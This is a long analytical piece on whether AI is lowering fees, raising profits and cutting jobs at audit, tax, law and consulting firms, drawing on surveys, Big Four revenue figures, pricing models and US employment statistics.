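Auditors' income also grew in 2024. The British Big Four's audit income rose 9.9%, about half the previous year's rate, and other audit firms' income rose 15.4%, according to ICAEW's *audit firm numbers decline*. Income depends on the amount of work as well as the price, so it is a weaker guide to price than fees for the same companies. The FRC also doesn't check the underlying figures that firms supply, and firms classify them differently, according to its *Key Facts and Trends in the Accountancy Profession 2026* (2026).

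These figures rule out a large, general fall in audit prices in the United States up to fiscal 2025 and in Britain up to 2024. AI might still have slowed the rise in fees, but the figures can't show what fees would have been without it.

Fees may not fall with hours partly because auditors use the time they save to do more work. In November 2026 KPMG announced its first AI-based audit of a company listed in Britain, a member of the FTSE 250. It said the technology produced better questions than its accountants about some aspects of the company's finances and examined some issues in more depth, although people still had to intervene (The Irish Times' *AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026)). Answering the extra questions takes time, so the client may get a better audit but not a lower fee.

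### What clients expect to pay

Many clients suspect that AI has produced savings they aren't receiving. FERF surveyed 95 people in finance, accounting and governance roles between September 2025 and January 2026. They split evenly on whether AI had improved the quality of their audits. John Minnich, the lead researcher, says finance chiefs are asking, "where are those savings going?" But only a third of respondents were considering a new auditor, and about half had kept the same one for more than ten years. Auditors can put off answering for a long time if most of their clients don't plan to switch.

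Source Global Research's *Will the efficiency gains from AI destroy the professional services industry?* describes a survey of just over 50 senior tax managers at large American companies. If AI helped to deliver the same tax advice, 66% expected to pay less for it. Of those, 70% would spend the savings on other tax projects.

If every client now spends $100 and the 66% get the 30% price cut that clients in the survey thought possible, spending falls by about $20 per client. Clients who redirect their savings put back $14 of that on average, leaving average spending at $94. On these answers, cheaper advice alone would shrink the market by about 6%.

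Source Global Research nevertheless expects the American market for tax advice to grow from $42 billion to $49 billion. It subtracts $12 billion for lower prices and adds $19 billion for services it expects clients to find more valuable. Every client surveyed expected to pay more if the firm delivered more value, but they may be less willing when they see the bill. Source Global Research also sells firms a model for planning around AI. The gain seems less certain than the loss, because clients and firms both expect the savings but firms have yet to sell the more valuable services.

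Consulting clients disagree about whether AI will raise or lower fees. In Source Global Research's data on Britain and the United States, 82% of clients expected AI to speed up consultants' work, but only 48% expected it to make the work cheaper. The other 52% expected fees to rise. Clients who thought AI would improve the work were more likely to expect higher fees.

Of 219 small American accounting firms that use Ignition's software, 80% intended to raise prices in 2026, according to The Trusted Professional's *Firms Plan Fee Increases in 2026 as Value Pricing Accelerates* (2025). Thirty-seven per cent planned a rise of about 5%, and 30% a rise of about 10%. The most common reason was higher business costs, cited by 40%, while 18% wanted better margins. These were plans rather than actual increases, and 28% said that fear of losing clients held them back.

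### Why the best price can rise as AI improves

Better AI can lead an expensive firm to raise its price even if the AI helps only its cheaper rivals. Zhang and colleagues prove this under certain conditions, in a model of law firms that would also fit a large accounting firm.

In the model, the expensive firm does flexible work for clients who let their advisers use AI and restricted work for clients who forbid it, perhaps because the matter is confidential or a mistake would be very costly. The firm charges the same price for both. When the price rises, it loses flexible work faster than restricted work.

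Suppose an hour of work costs the firm $400 to provide, and each $10 increase in its hourly price reduces demand for restricted work by about 2% and for flexible work by about 4%. At its most profitable price, the firm sells 50 hours of each, so a $10 increase reduces its total hours by about 3%, or 0.3% per dollar.

If the firm raises its hourly price by $1, it earns $1 more on each hour it still sells but loses its markup, the price minus the cost, on the 0.3% of hours it no longer sells. The gain and the loss are equal when 0.003 × markup = 1, so the best markup is $333 and, at a cost of $400 an hour, the best price is $733. In general, the best markup is 1/λ, where λ is the share of hours lost to a $1 price rise.

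Now AI makes a cheaper firm's service worth $241 an hour more to flexible clients, and many of them leave the expensive firm. At the expensive firm's new best price, flexible work makes up only a quarter of its hours, so its average λ falls to 0.25%. Its best markup becomes $400 and its best price $800.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted hours | 50 | 44 |
| Flexible hours | 50 | 15 |
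| Best price per hour | $733 | $800 |
| Revenue | $73,300 | $46,700 |
| Revenue minus the cost of the hours | $33,300 | $23,300 |

*An invented firm whose cheaper rival improves its service with AI.*

The price rises 9%, but hours fall 42% and revenue falls 36%. The firm raises its price because that is its best response to losing work. The restricted clients get no benefit from AI and pay more.

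This result, which Zhang and colleagues call Proposition 1, assumes that the cheaper firm's price and the expensive firm's own use of AI stay the same. If the expensive firm also adopted AI, its costs on flexible work would fall, its price would drop, and it would keep more of the price-sensitive clients. The model also assumes that clients who forbid AI are less sensitive to price. Zhang and colleagues think this is plausible but say that nobody has tested it yet.

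### When the average rises but no price does

A firm that charges different kinds of clients different prices can report a higher average rate without raising any price, if it loses some of its lower-priced work. Suppose it sells 50 hours at $1,000 and 50 hours at $600, for revenue of $80,000 and an average rate of $800. If half the $600 work goes to another firm and prices stay the same, it sells 75 hours for $65,000. Its average rate rises 8% to $867, while its revenue falls 19%.

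A firm's average fee can change because its mix of work changes, so it is risky to treat that average as a price. This may well be affecting audit figures. According to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Big Four Lose Listed Clients, Focus on Large Audits* (2026), all of the Big Four lost listed clients in Britain in the three months to 11 February 2026, but the value of their audit clients rose because they were doing fewer, bigger audits. That shift alone could raise their average fee.

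Mid-sized firms have been winning more audit work. They audited 43 FTSE 250 companies in 2026, up from nine in 2016 (Bloomberg Tax, *Big Four Firms Dominate UK Audit Market, Smaller Firms Gain Work*, 2026). The shift began well before generative AI, but it may be speeding up. The five largest firms outside the Big Four increased their share of FTSE 250 audits from around 13% in 2024 to nearly 18% in 2025 (Umesh, *UK accountancy student numbers rise despite global decline*, 2026). The number of registered audit firms fell 9% in the same year, to 3,421, so very small auditors are not sharing in this growth.

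### Revenue without hours at the largest law firms

The 100 largest American law firms increased their revenue by 13% in 2025. Hours barely changed at the 50 of these firms for which Zhang and colleagues had data, so most of the growth must have come from rates, which rose about 9%. Some of the rest probably came from fixed fees and foreign offices, which count towards revenue but not hours.

The mix effect probably explains only a small part of the increase in rates. In the example with $1,000 and $600 hours, the share of $1,000 hours would have to rise from 50% to 68% in one year to raise the average by 9%. Rates also rose 7.3% across a wider group of firms that includes cheaper ones. More likely, most firms charged more for the same kind of work.

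AI may have had little to do with it. After inflation, the largest firms' revenue in 2025 was 11% above its trend from the 2010s, but it had already been 10% above in 2021, before ChatGPT and during a boom in company takeovers. Still, the figures show that an expensive firm can raise its rates substantially in a year when AI tools are spreading through its profession and cheaper rivals are winning work.

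IT consulting is an exception to the pattern of rising prices. Aiman Ezzat, head of the consulting group Capgemini, told the Financial Times that falling prices are a fact of life in his business. He laughed at a claim by the software maker SAP that its new tools could halve what clients spend on outside consultants, but agreed that the cost of installing SAP's systems has come down (The Irish Times). He said Capgemini would need three or four times as many people if it still worked as it did 20 years ago. Clients can see whether a system works, and several firms can install it, so competition passes on more of the savings than in audit or law.

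### Who bears the risk under each way of charging

If hours no longer measure the work, firms and clients need another basis for the fee. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos (2026), in *Pricing Consulting Services in the Age of Agentic AI*, argue that the best choice depends on whether the client can verify what the job cost the firm and whether it can verify what the job achieved.

| Way of charging | What the client has to check | Who bears the risk | If AI halves the hours |
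|---|---|---|---|
| By the hour | Hours and rates | The client, if the job overruns | The bill falls, if the firm reports its hours honestly |
| Fixed fee | Whether the agreed work is finished | The firm, if the job overruns | The firm gains until the next quotation |
| Subscription | Whether the firm is available | The client if it needs little help, the firm if it needs a lot | The firm gains until renewal |
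| Outcome-based | The result, and whether the firm caused it | The firm, if the result disappoints | The firm gains until a rival accepts a smaller share |
| Hybrid | Some of the inputs and some of the results | Both | They share the gain |

In their model, a hybrid fee should weight results and hours in inverse proportion to their noise, meaning the variance of each as a measure of the firm's actual effort. If results are four times as noisy as hours, hours should count four times as much.

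When a firm uses AI, its hours become a noisier measure of its work. A consultant who spends two hours with an expensive set of AI tools may produce the same report that once took a team weeks, and the client sees only the report. If hours become four times as noisy, they should count no more than results in setting the fee. If both measures are poor, the fee should depend little on either, because the firm will charge extra to bear the risk and the client will learn very little from either measure. A mostly fixed fee or a subscription is then better.

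Outcome-based fees work best when the result is easy to measure and clearly due to the firm. One example is a recovery audit, in which a firm searches a company's past payments for money the company can reclaim. Suppose a shop chain can pay $20,000 for the search or 25% of whatever the firm recovers, and the recovery is equally likely to be $40,000 or $160,000. The percentage fee is $10,000 or $40,000, an average of $25,000. The chain pays $5,000 more on average, but it pays nothing if the search finds nothing, and the firm has a reason to look hard. If AI then does the search in an afternoon, the fee stays at 25% until another firm offers to do it for 15%.

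Advice on whether to open a new shop is much harder to price by outcome. Software can record the shop's sales exactly, but it can't separate the quality of the advice from the manager's skill, the weather or a rival's closure. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos conclude that better measurement can only help so much, and that hybrid fees will be permanent for such work rather than a step towards pure outcome-based pricing.

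Some firms are already changing how they charge. McKinsey disclosed in November 2025 that outcome-based pricing brings in about a quarter of its global fees. Krishnan Chandrasekhar, who leads PwC's American tax practice, says time is becoming less relevant when the firm discusses price with clients. The paper compares its theory with public examples like these but doesn't test whether the new contracts leave clients better off. Brynjolfsson's Stanford lab has received a gift from Accenture, which didn't commission the study.

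The Irish Times reports that Bristol Myers Squibb pushed its consultants to stop billing by the hour. The company also pressed firms to replace the teams that serve it, because partners earn more by selling the same client more work at higher prices each year. It found that people new to the account were more willing to consider other ways of charging.

Auditors can't charge for results, so they charge hourly or fixed fees. With either type of fee, AI makes it harder for the client to judge the auditor's costs. KPMG could compare what its auditor, Grant Thornton, claimed about technology costs with its own costs. An ordinary company's best substitute is a quote from another auditor.

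## What happens to firms' profits?

If fees mostly hold while hours fall, firms keep some of what AI saves. How much reaches the partners depends on three numbers:

profit per partner = margin × fees per person × people per partner

Profit per partner is, by definition, margin (profit as a share of fees) times fees per staff member times staff per partner. Separating these is useful because AI can raise margin and fees per staff member while reducing the number of staff per partner. In a partnership, profit includes the partners' pay for their own work.

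### One job at three prices

Suppose a job takes 100 hours of staff time, which costs the firm $100 an hour, and the firm charges $15,000. The profit is $5,000, a margin of 33%. An AI tool then cuts the staff time to 70 hours but adds $500 in software costs, so the firm's total cost falls from $10,000 to $7,500.

If the fee stays the same, the profit rises to $7,500, or 50% of the fee. If the client pays $150 an hour, the fee falls to $10,500 and the profit to $3,000, or 29%. If competitors push the fee down until the margin returns to 33%, the fee is $11,250 and the profit $3,750.

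Now suppose one partner has 20 staff who each spend 1,500 hours a year on such jobs. Together they complete 300.

| | Before AI | Fee holds | Competition restores the old margin | Client pays by the hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee per job | $15,000 | $15,000 | $11,250 | $10,500 |
| Margin | 33% | 50% | 33% | 29% |
| Fees per person | $225,000 | $321,000 | $241,000 | $225,000 |
| People per partner | 20 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
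| Profit per partner | $1.5 million | $2.25 million | $1.125 million | $0.9 million |
| Jobs needed to earn the old profit | 300 | 200 | 400 | 500 |

*An invented team that does 300 jobs a year and shrinks in line with its hours.*

If the fee stays the same, the partner earns 50% more from a team that is 30% smaller. If competition lowers the fee until the profit margin returns to its old level, fees per person still rise by 7%, but the partner earns a quarter less. Rising fees per person are therefore weak evidence of rising profits.

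To earn the old profit, the partner needs 1.33 times as many jobs at $11,250 each, or 1.67 times as many at $10,500. Unless the partner wins the extra jobs from rivals, this requires a price elasticity of demand of 1 at the higher price and about 1.4 at the lower one. At $10,500, the team would also have to grow to about 23 people, three more than before AI. The partner could instead raise the hourly rate from $150 to about $179, which would restore the $5,000 profit per job while the client still paid 17% less than before.

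The table assumes that the team shrinks as soon as the hours fall. If the partner keeps all 20 people on full pay and finds no new work, fees and wages stay the same and the software adds $150,000 in costs. Profit then falls from $1.5 million to $1.35 million, even though the work takes fewer hours.

### The Big Four's revenue in 2026

The Big Four are networks of separately owned national firms. Each network publishes its global revenue but not its global profit, so we can use the worldwide figures to test only part of the formula.

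| Network | Revenue, fiscal 2025 | Revenue, fiscal 2026 | Growth in dollars | Staff, 2025 | Revenue per person, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | $70.5 billion | $74.5 billion | 5.7% | 470,000 | $150,000 |
| PwC | $56.9 billion | $60.2 billion | 5.7% | 364,000 | $156,000 |
| EY | $53.2 billion | $57 billion | 7% | 406,000 | $131,000 |

The 2026 revenues come from *Deloitte Sees 5.7% Increase in Global Revenue During FY 2026* (Bramwell, 2026), *Transform Today, Build Tomorrow* (PwC, 2026) and *EY Global Revenue Grows to $57 Billion in FY 2026* (Bramwell, 2026). The staff numbers come from Deloitte (2025), *PwC Reports Global Revenue of $56.9 Billion in 2025* (CPA Practice Advisor, 2025) and *EY Global posts 4% growth to reach $53.2 billion in revenue in 2025* (Consulting.us). KPMG is missing because its fiscal year ends in September and it usually publishes its revenue in December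 (Bramwell, 2025, *EY Posts 4% Jump in Global Revenue in 2025*). Its revenue was $38.4 billion in fiscal 2024 (Going Concern, 2025).

A weaker dollar raised these growth rates. In local currencies, Deloitte grew 3.8% and PwC 3.5%, so after inflation neither grew much. But revenue did not fall, as it would have if clients had quickly replaced these firms with AI.

Growth slowed most in technology work. Deloitte's technology and transformation business grew 2.5%, down from 4.7% a year earlier, while growth in its strategy, risk and transactions business fell from 5.5% to 4.4%, according to Business Quarter's *Deloitte technology growth slows amid AI shift* (2026). Audit and tax grew faster than both. At PwC, tax and legal work grew 6.3%, advisory work 3.0% and assurance, which is mainly audit, 2.6%, after adjusting for services that moved between divisions. PwC blames geopolitical and economic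 uncertainty for the slowdown in advisory work late in its financial year. Its revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose only 0.7%, after war in Iran and a slowdown in work for the Saudi government, according to The Irish Times' *PwC revenue growth trails Deloitte and EY* (2026).

Revenue per person has not risen sharply. PwC had more than 360,000 people in 2026, so its revenue per person was at most $167,000. That is up to 7% more than in 2025, or about 5% at constant exchange rates, and ordinary price rises explain much of the increase. EY's revenue per person hardly changed in fiscal 2025, when its staff grew 3.4% and its revenue 3.9%.

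### PwC in Britain and the Middle East

National firms publish more financial detail than their networks do. PwC's British firm reports its results together with PwC's businesses in the Middle East and the Channel Islands. In the year to June 2026, the group's revenue fell for the first time in more than a decade (The Irish Times, *PwC UK revenues slide for first time in more than a decade*, 2026). The group lost more than 4,000 staff, while its UK partners earned more than ever.

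| | Year to June 2025 | Year to June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | £6.35 billion | £6.16 billion | −3% |
| Average number of staff | 35,430 | 31,206 | −12% |
| Revenue per person | £179,000 | £197,000 | +10% |
| Staff per UK partner | 35 | 31 | −12% |
| UK partners' profit as a share of group revenue | 13.6% | 15.2% | +11% |
| Average profit per UK partner | £865,000 | £935,000 | +8% |

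*The staff-per-partner and profit-share rows assume 1,000 UK partners in both years.*

The revenue, staff and partner figures come from PwC UK (2025) and Business Quarter's *PwC group revenue falls three per cent* (2026). Stenlund's *Intäktschock för konsultjätten* (2026), a Swedish report that draws on the Financial Times, gives the number of partners as nearly 1,000. The figure for staff per partner is too high because it includes staff in the Middle East but not the partners there, though this affects the change between years less than the level.

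These figures resemble those of the invented team whose fee stayed the same. Firms had fewer staff per partner, revenue per person rose, and partners' profit made up a larger share of revenue. But AI probably wasn't the main cause of these changes.

Revenue fell because of the Middle East, where it dropped 15% to £1.7 billion. It grew about 2% in the rest of the group. Stenlund describes a second year of weakness in the region, with a slowdown in Saudi consulting, regional conflicts and currency movements. In February 2025, Saudi Arabia's state-owned Public Investment Fund also barred PwC from new contracts for a year, according to Going Concern (2025). PwC's consulting revenue across the group fell about 10% to £1.8 billion, while tax, audit and deals work was steadier.

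Some of the job losses also date from that earlier slump. PwC cut 60 partners and about 1,500 staff in the Middle East in 2025. People who left late in one financial year still count towards most of that year's average headcount but not the next year's, so these cuts could explain up to a third of the fall in 2026.

The group's revenue fell by about £190 million and its headcount by 4,224. If each of those jobs cost more than £45,000 a year, PwC saved more on staff than it lost in fees, even before counting any gain in productivity. Pay rises for the remaining staff and redundancy payments would reduce the saving. A firm with too many consultants and too little work can raise its revenue per person and its profit just by employing fewer of them.

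Ward-Brennan (2026) argues in *The Big Four must wake up from their pandemic dream* that the pandemic gave the Big Four false hopes of double-digit growth. If they hired for growth that never came, some of the job cuts would have happened without AI.

PwC's new AI-based audit platform can't have done much for these profits either, because it took on its first clients in July 2026, just after the financial year ended. PwC's staff already had other AI tools, but the results include little of the benefit the firm expects from the platform, its largest investment in audit technology.

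Partner pay is also an imperfect measure of profit. In the year to June 2025 the group's total profit rose 20%, from £1.14 billion to £1.37 billion, but the average UK partner's share rose by only £3,000. Firms can hold back profit in a good year and pay it out later, so part of the 8% increase in partner pay in 2026 may come from earlier profits.

### Margins at other firms

British firms' margins rose in 2025, although their revenue grew slowly or fell.

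| Firm | Revenue, 2025 | Measure of profit | Margin, 2024 | Margin, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PwC UK group | £6.35 billion | Total profit | 18% | 22% |
| Deloitte UK | £5.68 billion | Profit available to partners | 13% | 14% |
| KPMG UK and Switzerland | £3.6 billion | Profit before tax | 14% | 16% |
| Grant Thornton UK | about £746 million | Adjusted operating profit | 20% | 25% |

*Margins calculated from the firms' reported revenue and profit.*

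The firms define profit differently, so each firm's margin can be compared only with its own margin a year earlier. Even that comparison is doubtful for KPMG, because its British firm merged with its Swiss one in October 2024. City AM's *KPMG posts strong revenue growth in first UK-Swiss results* reports that profit rose to £576 million after what the firm called careful cost management in response to the economic cycle. The firm could have given the same explanation in many years before generative AI.

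At Deloitte UK, revenue fell 1% in the year to May 2025 while profit available to partners rose 4%, to an average of £1.051 million per equity partner. More recently, Deloitte's headcount fell, partly through targeted job cuts, while the pay of one of its chief executives rose by almost half (Harris-Davison, 2026, *Deloitte hikes pay for top boss while headcount shrinks*). EY's UK partners earned £870,000 on average as fee income rose and consulting struggled (Ward-Brennan, 2026, *EY partner pay jumps to £870k despite consulting slump*).

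Medium-sized firms' accounts need to be read just as carefully. Grant Thornton UK (2026) reports that its revenue grew 3% in 2025 while its adjusted operating profit rose 30%, from £144.6 million to £188.6 million. Revenue rose by about £22 million and profit by £44 million, so on this measure costs fell by about £22 million. The firm chose the adjustments itself, and it had recently changed how it pays its partners after selling a stake to an investor. In the United States, revenue at Forvis Mazars, one of the ten largest firms, grew 3.5% to $2.32 billion (Hood, 2026, *Forvis Mazars hits $2.32B in revenue*).

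Revenue across the American industry is about $195,000 per job, more than any of the Big Four earns per job worldwide. The comparison doesn't show that small American firms are more productive, because the Big Four's averages include many staff in countries where fees and wages are lower.

Margins are even harder to compare at the smallest firms. An accountant who works alone might bill 1,400 hours a year at $150 and spend $60,000 on an office, software and insurance. She would keep $150,000 of her $210,000 in revenue, a margin of 71%. That is five times Deloitte UK's margin, but only because her profit includes her own pay for doing all the work.

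She also has no staff to cut. Suppose she charges fixed fees and a $5,000 tool lets her serve the same clients in 980 hours. Her profit falls to $145,000, but she gains 420 free hours. If she fills them with new clients at the same fees, her revenue rises to $300,000 and her profit to $235,000. A small firm with a waiting list can therefore gain more than a large one that has to dismiss staff to realise its savings, while a firm with no waiting list mainly gains shorter working weeks.

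### Law and economic consulting

AI has not guaranteed higher profits for law firms. The British firm Pinsent Masons increased its revenue 3.3% to £703 million in its 2026 financial year, but profit per equity partner fell 7.2% to £740,000, according to Global Legal Post's *Pinsents' revenue tops £700m but PEP falls by 7%*. Its managing partner said the firm had invested in people, premises and technology. Rivals Simmons & Simmons and Ashurst reported double-digit growth in revenue and profit per partner. Ashurst's lawyers halved their drafting time in trials of AI tools, but one firm's good year doesn't show that the tools caused its growth.

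The economist Mona Birjandi and Mery Zadeh, who works for a company that sells AI governance services, see a clearer effect in economic consulting, where firms analyse data and supply expert witnesses for lawsuits. They point to Charles River Associates, which had 5.8% fewer consultants in fiscal 2024 while its revenue per consultant rose from about $621,000 to $727,000. These figures imply that total revenue grew by about 10%, so revenue per consultant would have risen by about 10% even if nobody had left. The rest of the roughly 17% rise came from having fewer consultants, and the figures don't show whether AI did the work of those who left.

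Birjandi and Zadeh expect firms to become smaller and more senior, with the sharpest cuts among economists with five to ten years' experience, who cost too much to supervise AI but can't yet testify in court. PwC began cutting jobs in its British audit division in July 2026, targeting the middle ranks, according to Harris-Davison (2026) in *PwC set to cut audit jobs amid market slowdown*. The headline attributes the cuts to a market slowdown, but such cuts also reduce the number of people per partner.

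### Competitors with fewer people

An established firm's extra margin lasts only until someone offers the same work for less. An AI-native firm, one that organises its work around AI from the start, may be best placed to do so. Suppose the job in the earlier example takes such a firm 40 hours and $1,000 of software, for a total cost of $5,000. At a 33% margin it would charge $7,500, which is what the job costs the established firm with its own AI tool. The established firm would have to match the price and make no profit, or lose the client.

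The new firm has costs that the example leaves out. It must find clients, insure itself against mistakes and hire people experienced enough to review the work. Licensing would also slow its entry into audit, so competition would probably reduce margins in bookkeeping first.

The established firms could also set up such businesses themselves. KPMG's American firm created a unit in September 2026 to build AI-native businesses (Umesh, 2026, *KPMG creates new division to accelerate AI-native ventures*). But a cheap new service would compete with the firm's existing one. If a firm makes a profit of $7,500 on a job that still sells for $15,000, moving that client to a $7,500 service that costs $5,000 to provide cuts its profit to $2,500. Its partners have little reason to do this until they expect a rival to take the client anyway.

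### The companies that make the AI

AI makers can take part of the saving by raising their prices. In the worked example, the tool saves $3,000 of staff time and costs $500. If the maker charged $2,500, the accounting firm would gain only $500, even if its own fee didn't fall. Several companies sell similar models, which limits what any of them can charge, but a firm that has built its methods around one supplier may find it expensive to switch.

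Technology companies could also sell to clients directly. KPMG partnered with OpenAI in July 2026 to develop systems for large organisations (Umesh, 2026, *KPMG, OpenAI partner to develop AI‑native enterprise systems*). OpenAI and Palantir have similar partnerships with Accenture, Cognizant and other consulting firms (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Big Four Firms Embrace AI to Revamp Corporate Service Offerings*). The consulting analyst Tom Rodenhauser told Bloomberg Government that technology companies could eventually undermine the Big Four's position. For now, they rely on consultants for access to clients, while consultants rely on their models. Clients that want software and a few engineers may be the first to stop needing consultants. The appliance maker SharkNinja, for example, analysed its promotions with Palantir's software.

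### The cost of the tools and of checking them

If the fee holds, the firm keeps $2,500 of savings on the job in the worked example. That would pay for 25 extra hours of review at $100 an hour, close to the 30 hours the tool saved, or just under 17 hours of a manager's time at $150 an hour. The extra margin could therefore disappear without a fee cut if the firm or its regulator required people to check most of the AI's work.

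Firms also spend heavily before they save anything. PwC invested $3 billion across its network in fiscal 2026, focusing particularly on AI and technology. That is 5% of its revenue, or about $8,000 per employee. Savings from AI don't help a firm recover this investment if clients demand them back or if they go into more thorough work.

Deloitte UK invested £158 million in technology in fiscal 2025, equal to a fifth of the profit available to its partners, or about £210,000 per equity partner. Partnerships fund such spending largely out of their owners' current income, so a partner who will retire in three years has less reason to approve a system that takes five years to pay off.

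### Private equity

Private equity funds, which buy stakes in businesses to sell at a profit some years later, offer a way round this problem. The fund provides money for technology and acquisitions, and partners receive cash or shares now in return for part of the firm's future profit. Cinven, a European private equity company, invested in Grant Thornton's British firm, for example. American state rules generally require CPAs to own most of an audit firm, so investors in American firms usually buy the tax and advisory business and leave the audits to a separate firm that CPAs own.

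Suppose a partner earns $500,000 a year and sells 30% of it, or $150,000, to an investor for eight times that amount, $1.2 million. If AI then raises the profit by 30% to $650,000, the partner receives $455,000 a year and the investor $195,000. The partner has the $1.2 million but earns less each year than before the sale, and the investor collects $45,000 of the $150,000 gain. Younger colleagues who become partners after the sale may get the lower income without the payment.

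Investors have an incentive to predict large gains from AI, because the prediction raises the price they can get for the firm. Grant Thornton UK's higher margin is consistent with their argument but is not a test of it. The partners now receive part of their pay as share-type awards and long-term retention plans, so the new profits are hard to compare with those of a traditional partnership.

### Running clients' back offices

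The Big Four are also trying to protect their income by selling managed services, which are long contracts like those Accenture sells, for work such as tax compliance or money-laundering checks. Bloomberg Government reports that PwC wants these contracts to bring in 20% to 25% of its global advisory revenue. At the 2026 level, that would be $5.2 billion to $6.5 billion a year. KPMG aims for 15% to 20% of its American consulting fees. None of the four firms has published how much it already earns from managed services.

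Such contracts used to need many staff and earn thin margins. The firms now expect AI to let them run the same services with fewer people and higher margins. They can also spread the cost of a tool over many clients, earn a steadier income and notice problems that lead to further sales.

When a firm's margin is thin, cutting costs can raise its profit by an unusually large percentage. Suppose a firm charges a fixed $10 million a year to run a client's accounts department, at a cost of $9 million. If AI cuts the cost by 20%, to $7.2 million, the profit rises from $1 million to $2.8 million. But an 11% cost overrun would wipe out the original profit.

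Competition could remove the gain before the contract begins. Suppose every bidder expects AI to cut the annual cost by 10% each year, from $9 million in the first year. The five-year cost is then about $36.9 million, and a bidder who accepts the old 10% margin would bid $41 million instead of $50 million. Spread evenly, that is $8.2 million a year, so the winner loses $0.8 million in the first year and makes a profit only if the AI improves as quickly as the winner promised the client.

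## Has employment in accounting fallen, and for whom?

Firms whose work takes fewer hours can employ fewer people, as PwC's British group did in 2026. But people who leave one firm may join another, work for a client or set up on their own, so only national figures can show whether accounting employs fewer people. American accounting firms have about 3% fewer employees than at the start of 2024, though the number of accountants across all employers was still rising in 2024. The evidence of lost opportunities is strongest for people starting their careers.

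### The totals since 2019

| American jobs | Earlier count | Latest count | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firms, including the self-employed | 1,185,400 (2019) | 1,315,900 (2024) | +11% |
| Accounting firms, employees only | 1,160,500 (January 2024) | 1,125,900 (October 2026) | −3% |
| Accountants and auditors, all employers | 1,449,800 (2021) | 1,579,800 (2024) | +9% |

*"Accounting firms" includes tax preparation, bookkeeping and payroll firms, and all their staff. The October 2026 figure is preliminary.*

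The first row comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services*, the second from its monthly payroll survey and the third from its occupational profiles. Much of the growth in the first row came in 2022, when employment grew 7%. It then grew 1.6% in 2023, 1.2% in 2024 and 1.0% in 2025, according to a Bureau index.

Growth of 1.0% in 2025 is hard to reconcile with the payroll survey, which shows fewer employees at the end of 2025 than in early 2024. Both can be right only if the number of self-employed people grew by roughly a fifth in a year. Differences in how the Bureau compiles the two series probably explain part of the gap.

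Revisions also make the trend uncertain. CPA Trendlines' *Outlook 2026* reported a record 1,163,600 jobs in the industry, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics later put every month from October to December 2025 between 1,126,000 and 1,134,000. The Bureau regularly adjusts its survey to match a fuller count of jobs, which is probably what erased the record. The difference of about 30,000 jobs is nearly as large as the whole decline since January 2024, so another revision could again change the apparent trend. Changes in a single month are even weaker evidence. Accounting Today's *Accounting lost 5,400 jobs in May despite positive employment report* covers the May 2026 loss, but in October the industry had only 500 fewer jobs than a year before.

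Other industries that use AI heavily did not all stagnate over those 12 months, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Industry | October 2025 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting, tax, bookkeeping and payroll | 1,126,400 | 1,125,900 | 0.0% |
| Legal services | 1,228,400 | 1,251,200 | +1.9% |
| Management, scientific and technical consulting | 1,860,000 | 1,905,700 | +2.5% |
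| Computer systems design | 2,379,700 | 2,354,100 | −1.1% |
| All non-farm jobs | 158.4 million | 159.3 million | +0.6% |

*Employees in the United States, seasonally adjusted.*

Lawyers and consultants have AI tools at least as good as those for accountants, and their industries added jobs. This makes it harder to attribute a flat year in accounting employment directly to AI. AI may still have affected accounting jobs, though, since demand for legal work may have grown faster.

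These industry figures also miss most bookkeepers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that only 14% of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks work in professional, scientific and technical services, the sector that includes accounting firms. The rest work for builders, shops, wholesalers, hospitals and other businesses. If the furniture retailer stopped employing its bookkeeper, the payroll count for accounting firms would not change, and it might rise if the retailer sent the work to an outside firm.

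### Pay

Accountants' median pay rose 8% between 2021 and 2025, from $77,250 to $83,680, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The median for all American workers rose about 11% over the same period, and consumer prices rose about 19%, so a typical accountant could buy about 9% less in 2025 than in 2021.

AI probably didn't cause most of this loss. Nearly all of it came by 2024, when inflation had been high and few accountants used AI daily. Between 2024 and 2025 the median rose 2.4%, about as much as prices.

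The lowest-paid tenth of accountants earned $56,020 or less in 2025 and the highest-paid tenth earned $144,090 or more, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages*. If firms hired fewer beginners, that alone would have raised median pay, so the median would overstate how well pay held up for accountants who stayed.

### What the official projections assume

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that employment of accountants and auditors would grow 5% from 2024 to 2034. It projects that employment of bookkeeping clerks will fall 6%, or by 85,600 jobs, from 2025 to 2035, while total employment grows 3.5%.

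The projected fall of 6% in ten years is slower than the decline of about 1% a year among accounting clerks between 1980 and 2018. It would be strange if bookkeeping jobs disappeared more slowly with generative AI than they did with spreadsheets and accounting packages. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace, because the Bureau has no data on how AI's effect on productivity will differ between industries. The Bureau adds that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than before.

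The Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusts some of its employment projections for AI where it finds convincing evidence. Most of these adjustments fall in a few areas, including the occupational groups that contain accountants and bookkeepers, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*. Some continue older trends in automation.

Past projections of employment for accountants have been far off. In 2022 the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected it to grow 6% between 2021 and 2031, to about 1.53 million, but the Bureau already counted 1.58 million in 2024.

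The Bureau expects about 144,100 openings a year for bookkeeping clerks, or about 9% of the occupation, all to replace people who retire or move to other work. The occupation could therefore shrink quite quickly with few dismissals. The people who lose out would be those who would otherwise have been hired, and layoff counts don't include them.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, published in August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University compared employment by age before and after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. They used monthly records from ADP, a large American payroll company, which show the age, occupation and employer of millions of workers. They ranked the occupations by how much of the work a language model could speed up.

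By mid-2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen about 6% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of older workers in those occupations had grown. Because a firm in trouble may stop hiring everyone, the researchers also compared young workers in exposed jobs with young workers in other jobs at the same firm in the same month. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs fell 13% relative to those in other jobs, a figure revised to 16% in November 2025.

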